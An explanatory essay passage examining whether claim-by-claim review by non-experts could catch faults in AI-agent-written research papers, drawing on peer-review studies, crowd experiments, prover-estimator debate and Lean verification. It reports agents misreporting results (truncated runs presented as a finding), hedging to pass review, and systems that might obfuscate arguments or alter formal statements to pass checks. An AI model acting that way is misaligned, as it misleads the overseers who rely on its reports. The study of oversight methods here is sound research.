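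The size of the experiment matters most for a negative result. Suppose a new alarm really catches 70% of harmful changes and the old one catches 60%. If each alarm is tested on 20 separate harmful changes, the new one will fail to beat the old one about 30% of the time. With 500 changes each, that falls to less than 0.1%. Researchers call an experiment underpowered if it is too small to reliably detect a real effect. In either experiment, the sentence "the new alarm did not beat the old one" could match the result file. A non-expert could look up the number of tests, but would need someone else to say how many are enough.

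One part of the TabPFN paper's negative result needed no experiment. The agent reported that its alarm could not detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stayed the same, as when the same kinds of patients start to have a different disease. An alarm that receives only the inputs can't detect such a change, because the inputs haven't changed. A checker would rightly approve the claim without noticing that it follows from the assignment.

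The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. According to Nguyen, the alarm beat two existing methods on artificial changes, but the paper did not compare it with them on real ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones. AUROC is the chance that an alarm scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A non-expert who saw the 0.60 could catch an unqualified claim that the alarm works well in practice. The missing comparison is harder to catch, because if a paper claims an advantage only on artificial changes, there is no claim about real ones to check.

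### Measuring cheerfulness by counting words

The personas agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa objected that they seemed hand-picked and that the results did not hold when the agent added five more. The agent also wrote or generated small sets of training text and gave little explanation of their size or content.

To measure a trait, the agent mainly counted how many of the model's words appeared in a word list for that trait. Africa called this potentially circular. If the training text is full of cheerful words, the model will probably use more of them, whether or not it has become more cheerful in any broader sense. A non-expert could understand this problem, but only if they saw both the training text and the scoring rule. If one checker confirmed that the text was cheerful and another that the word count had risen, neither would have a reason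 to object.

The agent also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. It trained a model only on the style of such answers and found no harmful behavior. Africa considered this potentially significant because it was unexpected, but also suspected that it was largely due to the small datasets, since harmful behavior is hard to elicit even under good conditions. A non-expert who saw a rate of zero in the result file would approve the claim, because they wouldn't know that the small datasets might explain it.

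### What the AI reviewers noticed

The agents could send drafts to three outside AI review tools and to their own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues compared this reviewer's final comments with the experts' criticisms. The table shows some of the matches, with a verdict on whether non-experts reviewing claim by claim would catch the same fault.

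| Paper | Expert's criticism | AI reviewer's comment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | A few failures do not prove that nothing can work | Six hand-designed signals do not establish that there is no advantage | Caught from the paper, if the general conclusion is on the list |
| TabPFN | The proposed alarm copies earlier methods | The method is off-the-shelf | Missed for want of expertise |
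| TabPFN | The agent rebuilt a rival method although its code was public | Beating a rebuilt version is weaker evidence than beating the released code | Missed for want of expertise |
| Personas | The traits seem hand-picked | The traits are the "friendliest possible case" | Missed for want of expertise |
| Personas | Counting words may be circular | A word list may measure the topic instead of the trait | Caught from the paper, if one checker sees both halves of the problem |
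| Personas | The method has no clear advantage over an existing one | The paper makes no clear claim of better control | Missed because no claim covers it |

The AI reviewer, which saw the whole paper and had a language model's broad knowledge of the field, named several faults that non-experts would probably miss. It was worse at ranking them, and listed the fatal faults among many minor ones. It was also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak reject for work that the experts rejected outright.

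The AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of the many rounds of revision. Its correct rejections of bad papers are weak evidence of good judgment, as were those of Sakana's first automated reviewer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports.

### Whether caveats help a paper pass

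The agents ran some of the additional experiments the reviewers asked for. One of these overturned the personas paper's main claim, and the agent reported that honestly. But when reviewers criticized the basic design, the agents usually narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Africa found the resulting prose "dense and heavily hedged". The agent's own reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

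Caveats probably do make a paper easier to pass claim by claim. The TabPFN conclusion could appear in three versions:

1. No signal from inside the model can improve the alarm.
2. None of the six signals tested improved the alarm.
3. None of the six hand-designed signals improved the alarm on these artificially changed tables.

A non-expert could object to version 1 but would approve the other two. Version 3 is the safest but the least useful to anyone who wants to build an alarm. With enough caveats, a claim does little more than describe what the agent did, which a reviewer can confirm from the logs.

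Reviewers would be right to approve the narrower versions, because a review of claims is supposed to establish whether they are supported. But it would be a mistake to treat a paper with no flags as a good paper. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible score for quality but called its honesty "commendable".

Caveats do more harm when they are far from the claim they limit. According to Nguyen, the introduction to the TabPFN paper presented the sweeping conclusion as a main contribution, while later sections discussed the limitations at length. The person who lists the claims could easily treat the sweeping sentence and its cautious counterpart as repetitions and merge them, so that a checker would see only the cautious one. To avoid this, the list should include the broadest version of each conclusion from the title, abstract or introduction as a separate claim.

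Heavy hedging could also have the opposite effect. A long sentence with five conditions is hard to check in fifteen minutes, so more people might answer "cannot tell". Some might mistake an admitted limitation for an error, as the AI referees did in the society of 936 agents. Kirgis and colleagues did not test how non-experts respond to caveats, so we don't know which effect would be stronger.

### Two papers and graders who knew

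Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders were also coauthors of the study and may have preferred their own answers to the questions. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though Africa would have left this side comment out of a real review. Someone who had not written the human paper might have cared less about that. But preference alone can't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewer had no competing paper and made many of the same criticisms.

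The assignment made a good grade harder to get. Nguyen had asked for a working alarm that exploits the special features of these models, so even a well-supported negative result would have fallen short. The agents had to write a paper and could not report instead that they had found nothing worth publishing. The graders also did not review a paper that human researchers had produced in six days, so their scores don't show how well people would have done under the same conditions.

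Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the core team, call the findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI systems will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that this could have influenced the study. The team tried to compensate by including people who disagreed with them and by publishing the reviews.

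A more technical objection is that a better scaffold might have produced better research. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that keeping track of time, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in reviewers depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. Some evidence supports this view. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets during the TabPFN run and five during the personas run, and each time the agent lost part of what it had been working on. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

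To test the objection, the team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. Sol had the same budget and ran into many of the same problems. Its experiments were again too small, it found no new method, and it reported a negative result. It did use data that had changed naturally, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger tests or for writing.

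The repeat run makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone was to blame. It doesn't rule out that a scaffold designed for research would do better, because the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw. The repeat run also covered only one of the two questions, and both expert reviews cover the papers by Opus 4.8.

### Whether newer models pick out the right findings

Stronger models have appeared since then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks, and that models are also improving on tasks that are harder to score. The two rejections from the summer may therefore already understate what agents can achieve.

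Epoch AI's study from the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), suggests that judgment remains a problem. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to distrust self-review.

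Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the results were not all bad. The study also measured how well models do one organization's work, not how often their papers contain false claims. But the personas agent did settle for a first attempt when it stopped exploring after five hours.

In Epoch's previous round of tests, a model mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery. That round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and limited how much text they could produce. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the limit was so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

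The 22% figure was real, so a checker who had only the table of results would approve it. To catch the false conclusion, the checker would need a log that gives the reason each run ended. If the log showed that a run had reached its text limit, a non-expert could see that the model had been cut off, and the fault would count as caught from the record. If the log showed only a blank answer, the checker would have to guess that the limit was the cause, which takes some experience with such experiments.

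## How well non-experts judge claims one at a time

A claim-by-claim reviewer would have no background in the field, unlike the researchers who rejected the two agents' papers. Several experiments measured how well people judge under similar limits, though none used papers by AI scientist systems.

### One step of an argument per judge

Ought's experiment with film reviews, the source of the weakest-link rule, comes closest to the hypothetical review by non-experts. Experts made claims about the critic Roger Ebert's reviews that were either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built the best case they could for each claim. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step of the case. Judges who saw only their own step rated how likely it was to hold, from 0% to 100%.

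The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than guessing. The full arguments had about four steps each, with seven or eight judges per step. With full arguments, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%.

Even that figure is somewhat inflated, because Ought chose the rule for combining the ratings after seeing the data, as it disclosed. That rule rejected a step if roughly the most skeptical judge rated it below 23%. Under a rule that gave less weight to the skeptical judges, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

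Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and most average ratings were above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false.

Eight of the nine false claims accepted under the second rule got through because judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One such claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason for his excitement, which was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history.

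Non-experts may miss faults that look easy to catch. Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence, and a checker would have to notice that something is missing from a figure to catch the invented temperature scaling result in Sakana's paper on wrong labels. It might help to make each checker point to the exact line, bar or table cell that supports the claim.

The experiment is also weak evidence that splitting an argument into more steps helps, because judges who saw the main claim with a few quotations and no subclaims did nearly as well. Ought's staff wrote the claims and picked ones that suited the format, so judges could do worse on ordinary claims.

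### Guessing which findings will hold up

A finding replicates if other researchers repeat the study and get the same result. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether each of 27 well-known findings would replicate. Each person read a short description of the hypothesis, the test and the main result. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* reports that 14 of the 27 findings had replicated, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 52% of the time.

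The participants were right 59% of the time. A second group, who also saw a measure of how strongly the original data supported the hypothesis, with a plain label such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time. This one-line summary by someone who understood the statistics added 8 percentage points, about as much as the 9 points by which the first group beat guessing.

Most of the errors came from expecting too many findings to replicate. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou report in *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (Social Science Space, 2020) that laypeople expected about 75% of the findings to replicate. If that share holds for the people who saw only descriptions, their accuracy of 59% implies that they recognized only about a third of the findings that failed.

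These non-experts were judging whether a result sounded plausible, which works better in psychology than in machine learning. One study reported that people became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*, a finding that failed to replicate. Non-experts can doubt that claim from their everyday experience of other people. Few people have similar intuitions about learning rates or quantum circuits, and many of the faults in AI-written papers involve plausible numbers.

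### Volunteers and paid workers who sort medical studies

Medical researchers have used crowds for years to sort publications. Sorting is simpler than finding faults, but it shows how well people with brief training apply a written rule to unfamiliar research. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of a psychological treatment, volunteers on the Cochrane Crowd platform trained on five practice records, then read the titles and abstracts of 10,198 records and marked those that might belong in the review.

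The volunteers found 109 of the 123 studies (89%) that the research team eventually judged eligible. They also marked 586 ineligible records as eligible. That is only about 6% of the ineligible records, but because eligible studies were rare, five out of six records the volunteers marked were ineligible. The researchers think more practice records would have helped.

In *Using Crowdsourcing to Evaluate Published Scientific Literature*, Brown and Allison (2014) gave a similar task to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who decided whether abstracts described human studies of nutrition and obesity. Only 19% of applicants passed the qualification test. The first two workers to read an abstract agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.586), much less than the two people who traced numbers in the agents' papers. Further ratings produced a consensus on 96% of the abstracts.

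If anyone could apply to review claims, applicants would therefore need to pass a test first, and perhaps four out of five would fail it. Those who passed would still far outnumber the specialists in any one field.

### Checking AI-written claims with AI help

The participants in *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026) were closer in skill to the non-experts in the hypothetical review. They were 15 students, most of them doctoral or medical students. Nearly all had read more than 20 research papers, but seven knew little about the subjects of the test. The students checked claims in AI-written answers to scientific questions, such as whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas less diverse.

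Each student spent ten minutes on one claim with a new tool and ten minutes on another with a chatbot that had access to the cited papers. The new tool splits a sentence into small claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can also open the relevant passage there. Afterward, the students rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence.

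A doctoral student graded the revised claims without knowing which tool participants had used. Claims revised with the new tool averaged 4.13 for correctness and 4.00 for overall quality, compared with 3.07 and 2.87 for those revised with the chatbot. All five significant differences favored the new tool. So linking small claims to evidence can help people who are new to a subject, at least when the evidence is text that a program has already found.

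The students weren't looking for planted errors, however, so the study gives no detection rate. All 15 used the filter for excerpts that directly supported the claim, but only seven used the one for excerpts that contradicted it. Review designers could show the contradicting evidence first.

*FactReview* reports a larger gain in a test with 36 papers. Its program checks each claim against the literature, the derivations and the code, then gives reviewers a list of problems. With that list, reviewers found 9.4 issues per paper rather than 5.6, in about a quarter of the time. Much of the gain presumably came from issues the program had already found, which a non-expert could also pass on.

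A non-expert would find it harder than a specialist to notice when the program was wrong. In a test on 300 papers, the program chose the correct label out of four for 79.2% of the claims. It approved 6.8% of the claims that annotators had marked as flawed or questionable. A specialist who doubts such an approval can check it, but a non-expert has little reason to doubt it and few means of checking.

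### What expert reviewers find

Experts also miss most of the errors researchers plant in papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Short training courses had little effect.

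Reviewers differed a great deal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors.

An earlier trial, reported in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998), had a similar result. The researchers planted eight weaknesses in a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Knowing the authors' names or having to sign their reports made no significant difference.

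These figures probably understate what experts can see, because a reviewer has no reason to continue after finding enough to reject a paper. One reviewer in such an experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, declared the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more if the journal wanted. But stopping early does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed that its patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

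Careful readers can overlook mismatches too. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in the report of a clinical trial, finding about two each. If many of these were simple contradictions between parts of the report, the readers knew enough to spot them but never compared the right two passages.

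Claim-by-claim review would address that problem, because someone has to compare each claim with its evidence. It would help less with the errors that Schroter and colleagues planted. A non-expert given the claim "we assigned patients at random" and a description of a biased procedure may well approve the claim because the description contains the word "random". The experts' low scores show that ordinary review misses many errors, but non-experts could still do worse. Researchers could test this directly with the same design, by planting known faults in sound papers, giving non-experts one claim each, and counting how many faults they report.

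### Forty claims and three faults

In the meantime, a calculation with assumed rates shows how individual judgments add up. Suppose a paper has 40 claims, of which three are faulty. A checker who receives a faulty claim has a 70% chance of catching the fault, and one who receives a sound claim has a 10% chance of objecting to it. If all the errors are independent, then

chance of catching at least one fault = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

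expected false alarms = 37 × 0.1 = 3.7

When a paper has three faults, the review almost always catches at least one, but it catches all three only 34% of the time (0.7³). The average paper of this kind gets 5.8 flags, of which 2.1 are right.

False alarms are the bigger problem. If reviewers wrongly flag 10% of sound claims, a paper with 40 sound claims would get at least one flag 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁰), so the weakest-link rule would reject nearly every paper, good or bad. Counting flags would help only a little, because a sound paper would get four on average and the faulty one 5.8, and chance alone shifts either number by about two.

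More people per claim would help. The table shows what happens if a claim gets a flag only when most of its checkers object, at fifteen minutes per check:

| Checkers per claim | Chance of catching at least one of three faults | Average false alarms | Chance that a sound paper gets a flag | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 3.7 | 98.5% | 10 hours |
| 3 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 68% | 30 hours |
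| 5 | 99.6% | 0.3 | 29% | 50 hours |

These improvements depend on errors being independent, which is unrealistic because faults in one paper often have the same cause. For example, all three faulty claims might treat "no significant effect" as proof of no effect. If there is a 70% chance that the instructions explain this mistake, the checkers would catch either all three faults or none. They would still catch 2.1 on average, but the chance of catching at least one would fall from 97.3% to 70%.

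People who check the same claim can also miss the same faults. If non-experts catch 70% of faults, they might all catch the same 70%, and five checkers would then catch no more than one. Judges in Ought's experiment repeatedly overlooked missing evidence, which suggests that non-experts share many of their mistakes.

A majority vote can even catch fewer faults than a single checker. If only 30% of checkers know enough to notice a particular fault, a single checker has a 30% chance of catching it, but a majority of three has only a 22% chance. Reviewers could instead flag a claim whenever at least one of the three objects, which raises the chance to 66%. But if each checker still wrongly objects to 10% of sound claims, this rule would produce about ten false alarms among the 37 sound claims. Checkers could explain each objection in a sentence so that an expert could quickly dismiss the bad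 ones.

One benefit of correlation is that if most mistaken objections come from a few badly written papers, fewer sound papers receive one, even though the total number of mistaken objections stays the same.

### When nobody can find the false step

The calculation also assumes that each fault is in a claim where a good checker could recognize it, which isn't always true. In an obfuscated argument, people can be sure that one of the steps is wrong without being able to tell which.

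One example comes from prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, even when nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose someone wants to argue that such a number, the product of two large primes, is prime. They divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges, each about equally likely to contain it, and make 100 claims of the form "there is no factor in this range".

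Exactly one of those claims is false, so a checker who receives one of them can only conclude that it's about 99% likely to be true. If all 100 checkers approve their claims for that reason, the weakest-link rule accepts an argument that everybody knows to be wrong.

This is a problem for debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and break the question into smaller ones, until a person can judge a single small point. A dishonest debater can choose the steps so that its honest opponent cannot tell which one to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, trace the problem to work Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020, in which such arguments arose naturally.

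None of the AI scientist systems tried to write an obfuscated argument, but a paper can end up resembling one by accident. A specialist who sees a score of 100% may be sure that something leaked from the test data but take much longer to find out where. In the hypothetical review, that suspicion would not count as catching the fault, because the checker has to say what is wrong. The problem could grow if developers trained systems to write papers that pass claim-by-claim review. Such training would reward removing faults, but also spreading an argument over so many steps that nobody can find the faults.

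### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a version of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the false step. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and supports the answer with a few subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

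The prover earns points for finding errors in the probabilities, and the estimator loses the same number. In the last round, the prover receives

reward = a × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.

In the example with prime numbers, the estimator can give the claim about each range a probability of 99%. If the prover picks a claim at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time, which averages to zero. To gain points on average, the prover would have to know where the factor is, and it doesn't. The estimator can still give the whole argument a low probability, because it knows that the number is not prime.

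Earlier rounds work similarly, but the program compares the estimator's probabilities with each other instead of with a person's judgment. The available reward grows each round, so an honest prover can recover the reward it lost while the estimator gave misleading answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation.

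The guarantee that honest provers win depends on several conditions, and the most restrictive is stability. An argument is stable with a factor of ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If ρ is small, the conclusion can still be right when some subclaims are answered wrongly.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so the claim that most studies favor the drug has a ρ of 4.

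An argument in which all 40 claims must hold has a ρ of 40. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion has an 80% chance of failing. The estimator can therefore defeat a correct argument of this kind by giving every step a small chance of being wrong. The method then rejects a true conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer kind of error.

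In many machine-learning papers, the main result depends on clean test data, a fair baseline and correct code, so a flaw in any one of them can invalidate it. A conclusion that several independent experiments support would be less vulnerable to a single flaw.

The prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim it uses, and the person at the end must judge correctly. Ought's judges often judged incorrectly, even with short quotations about films. The estimator's effort grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and almost 11 billion for ten. A flat list of 40 claims is therefore infeasible, and someone would have to arrange the claims as a tree with a few branches at each level.

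The result is a theorem about idealized debaters, who differ from a crowd of non-experts. But a review could also ask for probabilities. If 40 checkers each answered "95% likely", the person combining their verdicts would at least see that the remaining doubts could add up.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of the probability of each one on its own. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

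### The claim and the thing checked

Mathematicians can now avoid many errors in proofs by writing them in Lean, which lets a computer check each step. This is the ideal case for claim-by-claim review because the checking doesn't depend on a reviewer's stamina or expertise. Even after the program accepts every line, someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper.

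Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim made in a paper, the artifact a tool checks, and the verdict the tool returns. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artifact but doesn't ensure that the artifact matches the claim.

They list several ways in which a formal statement can differ from the original. Non-experts would have a different chance of noticing each one:

- A formal estimate involved m+5 derivatives where the text had m+4. Someone who sees the two formulas side by side could spot this without knowing what a derivative is.
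- A translation turned "odd" into "prime". Most people would notice if someone translated the formal statement back into plain English.
- Lean gives the greatest lower bound of an empty set the value 0, although mathematicians would normally call it undefined. A statement about the smallest object of some kind can therefore look meaningful when no such object exists. Only someone who knows this convention would object.

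If success means only that Lean accepts the result, the AI that writes the formal version has an incentive to keep revising until Lean does, even if that changes the statement. No program can reliably detect every such change. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that resolving ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in all cases.

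Their own, much simpler example is the claim that the largest value of x × e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is an exact value but true if it is rounded to two decimals. The program ran both versions, and Lean refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one. A person still had to decide which version the author meant, though here a non-expert who knows about rounding could probably guess.

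AI-written empirical papers have the same gap between claim and artifact, and it is usually wider. Claude Fable 5's count of 41 out of 41 runs was correct for the list it used, but that was the wrong list. In Sakana's workshop paper, the variable "hidden_states" held values from the wrong layer. In both cases, someone could do every check correctly and still approve a false claim.

Two of Eigner and colleagues' safeguards would suit non-experts. The first is to describe the artifact literally before comparing it with the claim, for example "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". One reviewer could write that description without seeing the claim, and another could compare the two. This would make reviewers less likely to read the claim into the evidence.

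The other safeguard is to change something that should matter and repeat the check. This would expose the script from the *FABSCORE* audit that never counted successes, because the script would still report about 85% if someone replaced the method with one that always fails. Making the change takes some programming, but anyone could understand the result. Eigner and colleagues tried their system on only two claims, without this safeguard, so there is no evidence yet of how many mismatches it would find.

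Several checkers can agree on a claim and still be wrong if they all rely on the same faulty source. One system has three mathematical tools check each claim separately, but the same AI writes the formal version for all three and can misread the claim each time. Human checkers have the same problem if they all receive the same wrong file. Five of them could trace a number to that file and unanimously approve it, which would make the mistake look more certain.
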